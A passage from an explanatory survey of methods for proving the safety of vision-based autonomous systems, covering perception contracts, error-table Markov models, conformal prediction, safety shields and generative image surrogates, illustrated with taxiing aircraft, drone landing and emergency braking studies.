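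The remedy is to fit the contract on one set of samples and test it on another, as Sun and colleagues do. A simulator can produce another 23,000 images with little effort. Li and colleagues did something similar in their first landing study, where 30 test flights produced about 30,000 new estimates, 98.6% of which were inside the contract. This is encouraging, but successive images from one flight are very similar, so the estimates amount to far fewer than 30,000 independent samples.

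Narrowing the conditions adds another bias. In one test, Li and colleagues began with 80,000 samples. Over six rounds, the algorithm removed the conditions with the worst estimates, along with their samples, leaving 62,638. The score rose from 85.9% to 89.1%. Some of this improvement is real, because glare and darkness make the task harder. But the algorithm may also have removed conditions whose estimates were poor only by chance. Only new samples from the final conditions could show how much of the improvement is real.

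Even knowing exactly how often estimates fall inside the contract would not satisfy the proof. The safety theorem assumes that *all* of them do, whereas the landing study aimed for 90% and the drone study for 70%. A single estimate outside the contract makes the theorem inapplicable, and the longer a run lasts, the more likely this becomes. The next estimate usually corrects the error, but the proof no longer rules out a crash.

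The percentages also depend on where the samples come from. Li and colleagues note that their guarantees make sense only if the distribution of states and conditions in operation matches the one used for sampling. Mitra and colleagues add that labelled data is plentiful in simulation but expensive in the real world, and that a simulator may not reflect actual operation. A contract for pedestrian detection would have to pass its test on images from real streets, and the people labelling those images would have to decide what counts as a pedestrian, which is the question the contract seemed to avoid.

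### Using a contract while the machine is running

An engineer can directly monitor whether the network's estimate falls outside M(x) only at test sites where other instruments measure the ground truth. Calculating M(x) requires the true state x, which the car otherwise relies on the network to estimate.

Păsăreanu and colleagues avoid this problem by deriving an assumption that refers only to the estimates. In their model, the aircraft starts on the centreline and each command has exactly one result. Because the estimates determine the commands, a monitor can work out where the aircraft must be and reject any estimate that would lead it off the taxiway. This amounts to dead reckoning, which tracks position from past movements, and on a real taxiway, wind and tyre slip would gradually make it inaccurate. The monitor is also strict. Using error rates from 11,108 images, the researchers calculated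 that the network would almost certainly violate the assumption at some point in a long enough run. The aircraft would then be safe but would have to stop or hand over to the pilot.

Another approach is to turn the contract around. The preimage of an estimate y is the set of all true states in which the contract permits y:

M⁻¹(y) = all states x for which y is in M(x)

Suppose a perception contract requires a car's distance estimates to be within 10% of the true distance. For an estimate of 24 m, the contract allows true distances between 21.8 and 26.7 m, and this range is the estimate's preimage. If the network conforms to the contract, the true distance is always in the preimage, so the controller can prepare for the worst case, which is the shortest distance. At 15 m/s the car needs at least 21.75 m to hold its speed safely. It may therefore hold its speed at an estimate of 24 m but must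 brake at 23.9 m, because the true distance could then be only 21.73 m.

Preimages also show what is needed to handle missed detections. If the network never misses a pedestrian within 21.75 m, then "nothing detected" means that the road is clear at least that far, and the car may hold its speed for another step. If the network can miss a pedestrian at any distance, the preimage of "nothing detected" includes a pedestrian directly in front of the car, so a controller that prepared for the worst case would never drive.

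Sun and colleagues learn this reverse map from data and call it an inverse perception contract. They trained a neural network to turn each estimate into an ellipsoid that should contain the true value. In a real flight test, a quadcopter had to find a landing pad with its camera and switch off its motors within a box 10 cm wide and 5 cm high. It landed safely with the inverse contract but failed without it. The ellipsoid missed the true position in fewer than 0.2% of test samples. However, the main source of error was poor synchronisation between the camera and the position tracking system, and the pad carried a printed marker similar to a QR code. Such a marker has an exact definition, so the experiment avoids the hardest part of recognising a pedestrian.

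*Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety* (Miao, Darir and Mitra, 2026) tested the idea on driving in bad weather. In the CARLA simulator, a car had to stay in its lane and keep its distance from the car ahead in 54 scenarios, which combined three roads, six kinds of weather and three steering methods. The car completed all 54 safely with perfect perception, but when it used two standard networks, one for vehicles and one for lanes, it was safe only in the 9 scenarios with clear skies. In the other 45, which had varying amounts of fog and rain, it hit the car ahead or left its lane.

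Miao and colleagues then trained another network on about 5,000 pairs of true states and estimates. For each new estimate, it produces a set of possible true states, and the controller acts on the most dangerous one. This made 33 of the 45 unsafe scenarios safe, and they took only 2.8% longer on average than with perfect perception. In the logs of the remaining 12, the true state was outside the predicted set at some point, so the safety theorem did not apply. On test data, the set contained the true state 91.2% of the time.

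The results differed greatly between the steering methods.

| Steering method | Unsafe scenarios without correction | Made safe by the correction |
|---|---|---|
| Pure pursuit | 15 | 6 |
| Stanley | 15 | 12 |
| Simple kinematic steering | 15 | 15 |

The roads, weather and networks were the same for all three methods, so a conformance figure for the perception module alone doesn't predict how safe the car will be. The steering method affects which states the car reaches and how much harm a bad estimate does there.

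The theorem also assumes that an action that is safe in the most dangerous possible state is safe in all the others. This holds for braking, because a car that brakes hard enough for an obstacle at 20 m also stops before one at 25 m. It is doubtful for steering, because the predicted set may include states near the left edge of the lane, where the car would have to steer right, and states near the right edge, where it would have to steer left.

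## Can measured error rates take the place of a guaranteed bound?

The safety theorems for error bounds and perception contracts require every estimate to stay within its limits, and in tests some estimates don't. An engineer can instead accept that the network will sometimes be wrong, measure how often, and calculate how likely an accident is. The result is a weaker statement, for example that the car stops for a pedestrian with a probability of at least 99.9%, but it may be good enough if the number is right.

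There are two main ways to use measured errors in place of a guaranteed bound. One feeds the measured error rates into a probabilistic model of the closed loop. The other, conformal prediction, uses test data to put a margin around each estimate. Neither requires a definition of a pedestrian in pixels, although people still have to label the test images. Both assume that future images will resemble the test images, and the probabilistic models usually also assume that errors in successive images are independent.

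### From an error table to the chance of an accident

A confusion matrix is a table showing, for each true class, how often a network predicts each class. *Leveraging Classification Metrics for Quantitative System-Level Analysis with Temporal Logic Specifications* (Badithela, Wongpiromsarn and Murray, 2021) uses one to calculate how reliably a car stops for a pedestrian on the pavement. The road has 65 cells, with the pavement next to cell 57. If a pedestrian is on the pavement, the car must stop in cell 56. Otherwise it must not stop in that cell, and it must never stop earlier. At each step the perception module reports "pedestrian", "object" or "empty", and the controller acts as if the report is correct. The car's speed, in cells per step, can change by at most one at a time.

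The error rates are made up for illustration:

| Report | Pedestrian present | Other object present | Pavement empty |
|---|---|---|---|
| "pedestrian" | 10/15 | 2/15 | 3/15 |
| "object" | 2/15 | 11/15 | 2/15 |
| "empty" | 3/15 | 2/15 | 10/15 |

For each position and speed of the car, an algorithm looks up what the controller would do after each possible report and gives that move the report's probability. If two reports lead to the same move, it adds their probabilities. This produces a Markov chain, a model in which the probabilities of the next state depend only on the current one. A program called a probabilistic model checker then calculates the probability that the car meets its requirements.

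One case can be checked by hand. A car that starts in cell 1 at speed 10 covers 10 cells, then 9, then 8, and reaches cell 56 only if it slows down at every step. The reports "pedestrian" and "object" both make it slow down, so each of the first nine reports has a 12/15 chance of slowing it. The tenth must be "pedestrian", because the car keeps moving at speed 1 for other objects. The car therefore stops correctly with probability (12/15)⁹ × 10/15, or about 0.09. (The paper prints 0.895, with the decimal point misplaced.) A car that never exceeds speed 1 can stop in a single step, so its probability depends only on the last report and is 10/15, or 0.67. The same detector is thus more than seven times as likely to stop the slow car correctly as the fast one.

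Engineers can usually tune a detector to find more of the real pedestrians, but it then raises more false alarms. Using the model, Badithela and colleagues found that this tuning makes the car more likely to stop for a pedestrian but also more likely to stop unnecessarily, so no setting is best for both requirements. Mitra and colleagues describe two later developments. One uses separate error tables for different distances. The other, a tool called PACTI, starts from the reliability required of the whole system and derives the error rates allowed for perception.

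### A taxiing aircraft with measured error rates

Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues (2023), in *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems*, applied this method to a real network, the TaxiNet system described earlier. They used the same three headings but divided the taxiway into five strips, each 3.2 m wide. On the same set of labelled images, the error rates for the heading were:

| True heading | Images | Estimated left | Estimated straight | Estimated right |
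|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 2,101 | 95.7% | 4.3% | 0% |
| Straight | 7,035 | 30.4% | 67.5% | 2.1% |
| Right | 1,972 | 10.7% | 37.7% | 51.6% |

The network is much worse when the aircraft points right, and the researchers suggest the camera's position may be the cause. The model covers only short stretches, because a separate planning program sets a new target point for each stretch. A calculation from the published model gives an aircraft that starts on the centreline about a 0.9% chance of leaving the taxiway within four steps.

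The researchers then added a run-time guard, a set of rules for detecting patterns inside the network that tend to accompany large errors. If an image fails the check, the system takes another, and after a set number of failures in a row it hands over to a fail-safe such as the pilot. About 82% of the images passed, and the network was more accurate on these. With the guard, the chance of leaving the taxiway falls to about 0.4%.

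Error rates measured on a limited number of images are uncertain, so the researchers used a tool called FACT to calculate confidence intervals for the final probability, at confidence levels from 95% to 99%. The calculation was so slow that they could not get beyond four steps within two hours. They also left out every error that never occurred in the data, such as mistaking a left heading for a right one. But seeing no such error in 2,101 images only shows, with 95% confidence, that its rate is below about 0.14%. Even an error this rare could matter, since it would make the controller turn the wrong way.

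Păsăreanu and colleagues describe the result as an average-case analysis, not a worst-case one. Their industrial partner, whose system was at an early stage, cared more about the trends than the exact probabilities. This seems the right way to use the numbers, because the finding that a more accurate network makes the aircraft safer depends less on the model's details than the 0.9% figure does.

### Five missed frames in a row

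Both models draw the perception error at each step independently of the step before. This assumption can greatly change the result. Suppose a detector misses a pedestrian in 5% of frames, and an accident happens if it misses her in five frames in a row.

| How the misses are related | Chance of five misses in a row |
|---|---|
| Independent of each other | 0.00003% (3 in 10 million) |
| After a miss, the next frame is also a miss 90% of the time | 3.3% |
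| One cause affects all five frames | 5% |

The confusion matrix is the same in all three cases, but the highest probability is 160,000 times the lowest. Misses caused by electronic noise in the camera may be nearly independent, but those caused by dark clothes, low sun or a dirty lens are not.

Lighting is a shared cause of TaxiNet's errors. Watson, Alur and colleagues report in *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception* that TaxiNet estimated the heading correctly in 91.25% of bright images but only 53.87% of dark ones. If half the runs are bright and half are dark, the average error rate is 27.4%. A model that uses this average gives a 0.16% chance of five wrong headings in a row. Calculating the chance separately for bright and dark runs, then averaging, gives 1.04%, almost seven times as much, because nearly all such sequences happen in the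 dark.

Watson and colleagues therefore use a separate error table for each condition. For a stretch of bright or dark taxiway, they calculate the chance of an error from each starting state and the states the aircraft may end up in if no error occurs. The chance of an error over two consecutive stretches is then the chance in the first, plus the chance of getting through the first and having an error in the second. Another rule bounds the error probability for any order of bright and dark stretches. Within each stretch, however, the model still treats successive errors as independent, so it doesn't account for a shared cause that hasn't been made a separate condition.

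Adding a second sensor raises the same issue. *Probabilistic Risk Assessment of an Obstacle Detection System* (2023) uses a Markov model of a driverless freight train's obstacle detector, which has two channels and a voter that combines their results. It calculates the probability that the detector misses an obstacle from estimated fault rates for each channel and processing stage. In a hypothetical detector where each of two channels misses one obstacle in 1,000, both would miss the same obstacle once in a million cases if their faults were independent, but up to once in 1,000 if fog blinded both.

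Engineers can measure the dependence between misses in successive frames by testing on video and recording how many frames each miss lasts. To show with 95% confidence that the detector misses fewer than 1 person in 10,000 for five frames in a row, they would need to test it on about 30,000 different people without one such miss. In *What to verify if your driving functions depend on machine learning?*, Fränzle proposes combining statistical guarantees for individual data points with the system's architecture and with constraints from the physical world. For example, a pedestrian seen a moment ago cannot have vanished, so the car can continue to allow for her while the detector misses her.

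### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction turns a set of test errors into a margin that holds with a chosen probability. Suppose an engineer has a calibration set of 99 images that weren't used in training, each with a known distance. She runs the network on each image, sorts the errors by size and takes the 95th smallest, say 2 m. For a new image, the true distance is then within 2 m of the estimate with at least 95% probability.

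The proof is short. If the new image comes from the same source as the 99 others, its error is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking. In 95 of these places it is no larger than the 95th of the old errors. In general, with n calibration images and a permitted miss rate α, the margin is the error at position

k = (n + 1) · (1 − α), rounded up

The proof holds for any network and any kind of image as long as the examples are exchangeable, which means that swapping the new example with any calibration example would not change the probabilities. The braking car could use the 2 m margin like the earlier error bound and brake 2 m sooner.

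Conformal prediction can also handle missed detections if the engineer counts each one as an infinite error. If 1% of a large calibration set are misses, the 95% margin can still be finite, but the 99.5% margin is infinite, so braking earlier cannot make up for missed pedestrians at that confidence level. For a network that chooses between labels, conformal prediction returns a set of labels instead of a margin. An unclear image might produce the set "pedestrian or empty", and a cautious controller would then brake.

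The 95% is an average over all states, so the margin may be wider than necessary where perception is easy and too narrow where it is hard. In *State-Dependent Conformal Perception Bounds for Neuro-Symbolic Verification of Autonomous Systems* (2025), Waite, Geng and colleagues let the margin vary with the state and search for the variation that gives the best safety guarantee. They obtained tighter guarantees than earlier methods gave on the mountain car, a standard simulated problem in which a weak car has to rock back and forth to get out of a valley.

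*Statistical-Symbolic Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Conformal Prediction* (2025) divides the states into regions with a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly changes and recombines the best divisions. A second program calculates every state the machine could reach if the errors stay within the margins. The calculation splits into branches when the machine could be in several regions, and the program merges some branches to save time, which makes the result less precise. In two case studies, the method was less conservative than earlier ones. Each region needs enough calibration data of its own, so finer divisions require more images.

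### A shield that works with sets of states

*Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (Scarbro, Imrie and colleagues, 2025) combines conformal prediction with a shield. The method first builds a shield that assumes perfect perception. For each true state and action, a model checker calculates the probability of failure within the next few steps, assuming that later actions are chosen to minimize it. The shield permits the action if this probability is at most a threshold λ. While the machine is running, the network returns a set of possible states, and the combined shield permits only actions that are allowed in all of them. For example, if the aircraft may be in the middle or on the right of the taxiway, the combined shield permits a right turn only if the turn meets the threshold from both positions.

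The paper proves a theorem for the ordinary shield. With perfect perception, a safe starting state and at least one permitted action in every state reached, the probability of failure within n steps is at most

1 − (1 − λ)ⁿ

This improves on shields that only compare each action with the safest one available, because even the safest action may be very dangerous. But the bound on the probability of failure grows quickly with the number of steps. With λ = 0.1, the strictest threshold in the experiments, it reaches 96% after 30 steps. Keeping it below 1% for 30 steps would require a λ of about 0.0003. The real probability may be much lower, but the theorem doesn't show this.

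For imperfect perception, the paper relies on an experiment. A small simulated robot took the place of the taxiing aircraft, and its camera produced 5,500 images of 240 by 320 pixels. Of these, 60% were used to train the network, 10% to adjust the training, 15% for calibration and 15% for testing. As in the earlier study, five positions and three headings gave 15 states. The aircraft could go straight, left or right, with a small chance that wind or an actuator fault would change the result. The shield looked five steps ahead.

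The researchers used conformal confidence levels of 95%, 99% and 99.5%, and λ values of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3. For each combination, they considered three controllers, which choose the worst, a random or the safest permitted action. They compared these with an ordinary shield that relies on the network's single best estimate.

The conformal shield generally reduced the probability of failure over runs of up to 30 steps. It also introduced stuck states, in which no single action is permitted for every state in the set. At the 95% level, these were rare enough that the aircraft completed its run more often than with the ordinary shield. At 99% and 99.5%, the sets became so large that the aircraft often got stuck and completed fewer runs. A stricter λ also made it get stuck more often.

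Getting stuck may be acceptable on a taxiway, where an aircraft can stop and call for help, but an aircraft about to touch down cannot stop. Scarbro and colleagues do not address how to choose a fail-safe action for stuck states.

These results depend on the same kind of model as the earlier taxiing study. Its transition probabilities are the observed frequencies with which the network returned each set of states for each true state. The 825 test images average only 55 per state, and the model again treats successive errors as independent. Calibration also uses only 825 images, so the 99.5% level is set by the 822nd smallest score, and a handful of difficult images determines how large the sets are.

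### What 200 safe steps cost

A margin that holds with 95% probability for one image is of little use to a machine that makes several decisions a second. If errors were independent, the probability of the margin holding for 200 steps in a row would be 0.95²⁰⁰, or about 1 in 28,000.

The union bound gives a guarantee for the whole run without assuming independence. It states that the probability of at least one miss is never greater than the sum of the probabilities for the individual steps. To be 99% sure that the margin holds throughout 200 steps, an engineer can therefore allow a miss rate of 0.01/200 = 0.00005 per step. The position k in the ranking must not exceed n, since there is no error beyond the largest, which means that

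n ≥ 1/α − 1 = 1/0.00005 − 1 = 19,999

Covering 200 steps, which is 40 seconds of driving at five decisions a second, requires at least 19,999 calibration images. With exactly that number, the margin equals the largest error on any of them, so a single unusual image determines how early the car brakes. An hour of driving has 18,000 steps and would require 1,799,999 images.

Alternatively, the engineer can calibrate on complete runs and record only the largest error in each. Each run then counts as one example, so she needs 99 runs for 99% confidence. This method also accounts for errors that persist over many frames. But 99 runs of 200 steps contain 19,800 images, so the amount of data is almost the same. The new run as a whole must also be exchangeable with the old ones, including the way the controller drives.

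Even then, the 99% is an average over all the calibration sets she might have drawn. With 19,999 images, there is a 1 in 20 chance that the true miss rate per step is at least three times the intended rate. The union bound over the 200 steps then gives 97% or less instead of 99%.

### Different light and a different controller

Measured error rates and conformal margins both lose their guarantee if conditions change. If 10% of the calibration images show night scenes, a margin that holds for 95% of images overall could hold for 99% by day and only 59% by night. For someone who drives only at night, the margin would then fail on 41% of images, even though the calibration was correct. A confusion matrix that mixes day and night has the same problem. Separate tables or margins help if the engineers know which conditions matter and the machine can detect which one it is in. Păsăreanu and colleagues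 use a single set of error rates and assume that the distribution of images stays fixed over time.

The controller can also change which images the network sees. Calibration data, like the training data behind an error bound, provides little information about positions that the vehicle rarely visited during recording. TaxiNet is most accurate on the centreline, probably because most of its training images came from there.

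For this reason Scarbro and colleagues could not prove their guarantee for imperfect perception, which was that an action permitted by the conformal shield would be safe with the chosen probability if perception were perfect from the next step on. The proof would be straightforward if the calibration images came from an aircraft already using that shield, but the engineers need the images before they can build it. The paper suggests collecting new images with the shielded aircraft, recalibrating and repeating, but leaves open whether this would work.

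An error table with a separate row for each true state handles part of this problem. If the new controller takes the aircraft to the edge more often, the Markov model accounts for it, because it calculates how often the aircraft visits each state and uses the error rates measured there. A single conformal margin for all states lacks this protection, but state-dependent margins have it. However, a strip 3.2 m wide is coarse. One controller may enter it near the inner edge and another near the outer edge, and the network may perform quite differently in the two places.

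### A range of models in place of one

The single error distribution in these models is almost certainly slightly wrong. *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy* (Peper, Miao and colleagues, 2025) replaces it with a range of distributions and checks whether the error distribution in a new environment falls within that range.

The analysis begins with a confidence interval for each error rate. If a particular estimate appears for 20 of 200 images from one state, its true rate is probably between about 6% and 15%. Using such intervals as transition probabilities produces an interval Markov decision process, which represents many possible systems at once. The model checker then uses the worst probabilities that the intervals allow. The result is a nested guarantee, such as 95% confidence, based on the data, that the machine reaches its goal safely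 with a probability of at least 70%.

The researchers collect labelled data in a new environment. For each state, they start with the belief that all error distributions are equally plausible and update it with the new counts. They draw many distributions from the updated belief and calculate what share lies within the original intervals. They use the median share over all states to measure how well the old model fits the new environment.

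In the first test, a simulated agent had to reach a point in a 12-by-12-unit square without hitting two of the walls. The researchers divided the square into 576 tiles and collected 200 estimates in each. In four data sets of 1,000 runs from the original environment, every run succeeded, and the measure of fit was between 0.65 and 0.78. In ten environments with a constant error of 2.45 to 3 units added to the estimates, the success rate fell from 50.5% to 2.5%, and the measure was zero in all ten, so the method distinguished every one of them from the original.

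But the added errors were large, given that the agent only had to come within 2 units of its target. The test excluded smaller shifts because it was unclear whether those environments were outside the model. It therefore doesn't show whether the method would detect a moderate change, such as a slightly dirty lens.

The guarantee was also much weaker than the agent's actual performance. For the original environment, the model checker could only show that the probability of success was at least 58%. In another test, halving the tile width from 1 unit to 0.5 raised the guaranteed probability from 3.6% to 99.98%. Smaller tiles are more precise but require data from more states, and the measure of fit fell from 0.46 to 0.41.

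The second test used camera images of the mountain car with artificial noise. The researchers divided the car's positions and speeds into 1,008 tiles and collected 100 images in each. They proved a 99.91% chance of reaching the goal from two starting states, but in both the car was already close to the goal and moving near its top speed. The paper names scalability as the main limitation.

Peper and colleagues no longer have to assume that they know the error distribution exactly or that it is the same everywhere. Their guarantee still has several conditions:

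- The controller and the physics must be known.
- The recorded runs must be independent samples from the environment in question.
- The model still draws the conditions anew at every step, so a pedestrian in dark clothes who is hard to see for three seconds doesn't fit it.
- The theorem about new environments applies to the most conservative measure of fit, which is determined by the worst state. The experiments use the median, so up to half the states may fit less well than the reported number.

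The published algorithm also fails to adjust its confidence intervals for the number of states, though it does adjust them for the number of possible estimates in each state. With 576 states and a 5% error allowance for each, the intervals could be wrong in up to 29 states on average. Dividing the allowance among the states would fix this but widen the intervals and further lower the guaranteed probability.

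## Can the camera and the scene be modelled well enough to prove safety from images?

Perception contracts, error tables and conformal margins all describe the network's output and leave the camera out of the proof. The alternative is to include the camera by writing or training a surrogate, a function g that takes the true state x and a few other numbers z, called latents, and returns an image. The latents stand in for the surrounding conditions e, such as the light. Composing the surrogate with the network N gives a single function N(g(x, z)) that maps the state and latents to an estimate. Its input is a handful of numbers instead of thousands of pixels, and a verifier can bound its output much as it does in a robustness proof.

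The surrogate, g, supplies the part of the specification that nobody could write. "Every image that shows a car 5 metres ahead" becomes "every image that g can produce for a distance of 5 metres". *Scalable Surrogate Verification of Image-based Neural Network Control Systems* (Cai, Fan and Bak, 2024) describes this replacement as practical to work with. A network that always reports a clear road could be proved robust, but it could not be proved correct on these images. The proof applies to a real machine only to the extent that g matches the camera and the scene.

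### Runways drawn by geometry

For a runway, geometry provides a surrogate without training. *NNLander-VeriF* (Santa Cruz and Shoukry, 2022) models the runway's two edges as straight lines and the camera as a pinhole. Each pixel of the image is 1 if an edge passes through it and 0 otherwise. The state is the aircraft's pitch and its position across, above and along the runway.

To use an existing verifier, they had to rewrite the camera as a neural network. The networks that verifiers handle best compute functions made of straight pieces, but a camera divides by distance. Straight pieces can only approximate the resulting curve. Santa Cruz and Shoukry therefore changed the coordinates. They describe the aircraft's state by the places where the two ends of a runway edge appear in the image, (p₁, q₁) and (p₂, q₂), and add a fifth number, r = p₁q₂ − q₁p₂. A pixel at (a, b) is on the line through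 the two points exactly when

a·(q₂ − q₁) − b·(p₂ − p₁) − r = 0

For each pixel, a and b are constants, so the left side is linear in the five coordinates, and a network with hand-set weights can draw the runway. The awkward division is now part of the physics, which a separate calculation handles by finding the safe control actions for each small region of states. The verifier then checks that the joined network produces only those actions.

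Santa Cruz and Shoukry object that other models of perception have only been tested on samples. Their camera model needs no samples, but its images contain only runway edges. A real aircraft would first need software to extract those edges from a photograph, and that software would have no specification either.

Mitra and colleagues describe a more general method, in which the scene is a collection of triangles from a 3D design program. Since an image has a limited number of pixels, a small movement of the camera often leaves it unchanged. The method divides the possible camera positions into regions that produce identical images, then follows each region through the control loop. The number of regions can be huge. The largest scenes tested were synthetic roads with 800 triangle edges, enough for about 44 boxes at 18 edges each, and they took about an hour. A later version groups many images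 into one "interval image" and can be used on considerably larger problems.

### The simulator as the specification

Many perception networks learn from simulated images. *CAMUS* (Girard-Satabin, Charpiat and colleagues, 2019) proposed using the simulator to state the property to be proved. A simulator takes a list of parameters, such as where a pedestrian stands, and returns the corresponding image. "For every setting that puts a pedestrian in front of the car, the network detects one" is therefore a precise statement about two programs, the simulator and the network. It also defines a pedestrian, though only by stipulation, as whatever the simulator draws as one.

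Proving this statement would require reasoning about the simulator's code, and a realistic driving or flight simulator is far too complicated for that. A learned surrogate is in effect a small copy of the simulator that verifiers can process.

### A generator for runway images

*Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models* (Katz, Corso and colleagues, 2021) trained such a copy for an aircraft that taxis down a runway at 5 m/s with a camera on its wing. The perception network is similar to TaxiNet but much smaller. It estimates the distance p from the centreline and the heading error θ from 8-by-16-pixel greyscale images. The steering angle is −0.74p − 0.44θ.

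Their surrogate is a generative adversarial network (GAN). Its generator turns a state and two latent variables into an image, and is trained against a discriminator, which is trained to distinguish generated images from those in the training set. The latent variables represent variation at a given state, mainly whether a dash of the centreline is in view. The training set was 10,000 images of one 200-metre stretch of runway in the flight simulator X-Plane. Katz and colleagues left other weather and times of day to future work.

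They divided the states into a 128 by 128 grid of cells. For each cell, a verifier calculated the smallest and largest steering angles that any generated image could cause, and they used these angles and the aircraft's physics to work out which cells it could reach next. They proved that the aircraft stays on the runway from any starting position on it, as long as the heading error is reasonably small. If the initial heading error is less than 10 degrees, the aircraft gets near the centre within 16 seconds and stays there. The analysis was inconclusive where the aircraft is near the edge and points outwards, probably because it can no longer turn in time.

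The generator often produced faulty images near the ends of the latent range, so Katz and colleagues cut the range of each of the two latents from ±1 to ±0.8, which keeps 64% of the possible pairs of values. The cut is sensible, since a proof shouldn't fail because of images that no camera would take. But the proof then covers only images generated from the smaller range, and a latent of 0.8 doesn't correspond to any condition a pilot could check.

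### Errors that grow with every step

The method counts a cell as reached if the aircraft could reach any part of it, so it overestimates where the aircraft can go, and the error accumulates. Cai and colleagues show that this error can be severe, using an emergency braking system in a car approaching a stationary vehicle. The system uses images of 32 by 32 pixels and makes a new braking decision every 0.05 seconds. The grid covers distances up to 60 m and speeds up to 30 m/s with 100 by 100 cells, each 0.6 m by 0.3 m/s.

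Suppose the car is almost 60 m from the obstacle and creeps forward at 0.3 m/s. In one step it moves 1.5 cm, which may take it just into the next cell. The method then assumes the car could be anywhere in that cell, including 60 cm closer to the obstacle, and starts the next step from there. After 100 steps, the calculation cannot rule out a collision, although the car has moved at most 1.5 m. Cai and colleagues could not prove any state safe when they analysed one step at a time.

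Two changes reduced the error. Composition joins the physics to the network, so the verifier can track which action belongs to which state. The earlier method combined the worst state in a cell with the worst action in it, even if no image led to both. Unrolling chains two or three steps of the control loop into one large network, so results are rounded to whole cells less often. In the taxiing problem, these changes reduced the region where the aircraft finally settles from 661 cells to 240. The table shows the braking results with three steps at a time.

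| Braking decisions per second | Cells proved safe | Cells with a crash in simulation | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 2,669 | 3,463 | 3,868 |
| 10 | 5,739 | 3,521 | 740 |
| 5 | 6,035 | 3,617 | 348 |

The slower controllers crash slightly more often but are much easier to verify, because the car moves further in each step and the rounding matters less. An engineer who chose the controller with the most provably safe states would get the worst of the three. *Verification of Neural Network Control Systems in Continuous Time* (2024) addresses the accumulated error by treating the motion as continuous instead of dividing it into steps.

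### How much variation does the proof cover?

The braking generator has four latents. In training, each came from a standard normal distribution, so most values were between −2 and 2. For verification, Cai and colleagues limited each latent to ±0.01. A latent drawn from the training distribution falls in that range 0.8% of the time, and all four do about 4 times in a billion. The proof therefore covers little more than one image for each distance.

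Geng, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Deterministic World Models for Verification of Closed-loop Vision-based Systems*, remove the latents. A world model is a learned model that predicts what a machine will observe, and theirs produces one image of 96 by 96 pixels for each state. They argue that latents have no physical meaning, so nobody knows which range to verify, and that a wide range makes the calculated sets grow very large. They train the model so that its image resembles the real one and leads the controller to choose the same action.

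Geng and colleagues then used conformal prediction to extend the result to the original system. They started pairs of runs from the same state, one with the original camera and one with generated images, and recorded the largest gap between the two. From these gaps they calculated a margin that covers 95% of runs and added it to the final set of reachable states. The original camera's images came from a simple simulator. The last two columns of the table cover the starting cells that succeeded in tests, and show the share of them that the method could also prove successful.

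| Task | Margin | Proved without the margin | Proved with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balance a pole on a cart | 0.093 | 85% | 13% |
| Drive the mountain car uphill | 0.022 | 96% | 94% |
| Swing a pendulum upright | 0.049 | 93% | 65% |

The pole has to end within 12 degrees (0.209 radians) of vertical. The margin takes up almost half of that, so the calculated angle has to stay within 6.7 degrees. A later version of the paper claims guarantees only for the surrogate and leaves the transfer to the real system for future work. It also reports that the camera model and controller network cause most of the exaggeration in the calculated sets, on average 67% to 78% depending on the task, and that the physics causes the rest.

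### A latent with a physical meaning

*Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems* (Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett, 2026) reintroduces variation but ties it to physical quantities. In its colour version of the braking problem, the only latent variable is the sun's altitude, from 0 to 90 degrees. A proof over this range covers conditions that people can name and check, like the light levels and sun angles in the landing contracts.

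The model builds an image in three stages:

1. A linear layer turns the state into 32 coarse maps of 4 by 4 values.
2. Three further layers each double the resolution, up to 32 by 32.
3. The sun's altitude z adjusts the last set of maps and then the image itself. Each map h becomes (1 + γ(z))·h + β(z), where γ and β are linear functions of z plus a constant.

The sun therefore brightens or dims each map as a whole and cannot move the obstacle. For the same reason, the model can imitate a lengthening shadow only by fading one pattern out and another in. Verifiers can bound every operation in the model, including the product of γ(z) and h.

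Akinwande and colleagues trained the model on images from simulated drives in CARLA, with the sun fixed during each drive. It has 28,591 parameters and trains in about 30 seconds. On images from drives it had not seen, its typical pixel error was 0.118 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.191 for a GAN with 130 times as many parameters. The comparison gave the new model an advantage, because it received the true altitude of the sun for each image while the GAN's latents stayed at their central values. The GAN's training images are also unpublished and may have looked different. On the taxiing images, with models of equal size, the new model's error was 0.032 and the GAN's was 0.041, even though the GAN had seen the test images in training.

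During verification, the sun's altitude may change at every step, even from noon to sunset in 0.05 seconds. Such jumps are unrealistic, but a proof that allows them also covers every constant altitude and every gradual change. Unlike the probabilistic models of taxiing, the proof doesn't need to assume that errors are independent.

### Every cell of the braking grid

Akinwande and colleagues also developed a stronger verification procedure, which applies increasingly expensive methods to each cell:

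- **Falsification** simulates thousands of runs with random starting states and latents. One confirmed crash marks the whole cell as falsified.
- **Forward analysis** calculates the possible images, then the possible braking commands, then the possible next states, and repeats. The cell is verified if the car has certainly stopped before it could have reached the obstacle.
- **Refinement** tightens the bounds and splits the cell into smaller pieces, usually up to 36.
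- **Symbolic analysis** treats several steps at once, like unrolling.
- **Backward analysis** starts from the crash and calculates which states could lead to it. If the forward analysis ends in none of these states, the cell is verified.

They applied the procedure to Cai and colleagues' greyscale GAN and to their own colour model, both at 20 decisions per second. A GPU-hour is one graphics processor running for one hour.

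| | Greyscale, GAN | Colour, world model |
|---|---|---|
| Falsified | 3,464 | 3,498 |
| Verified by forward analysis | 2,208 | 305 |
| Verified by refinement | 551 | 156 |
| Verified by symbolic analysis | 3 | 0 |
| Verified by backward analysis | 3,774 | 4,216 |
| Undecided | 0 | 1,825 |
| GPU-hours | 1,043 | 550 |

In greyscale, the procedure verified 6,536 cells and left none open, while the earlier method left 3,868 open. This is a large advance in verification, but the greyscale surrogate is still the GAN with latents limited to ±0.01, so the complete result covers very little variation in the images. The colour result covers the sun's full range and settles over 80% of the grid, leaving 1,825 cells open. Akinwande and colleagues had not yet analysed 1,822 of these, and estimate that the whole grid would take about 3,600 GPU-hours.

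The colour result is for a simpler convolutional network that replaced the benchmark's perception network, which uses the attention mechanism found in language models. The original network was more accurate, with an average distance error of 17 cm compared with 38 cm for the simple one, but it was much harder to verify. In a test limited to 10 GPU-hours, the procedure verified 10 cells with the original network and 120 with the simple one.

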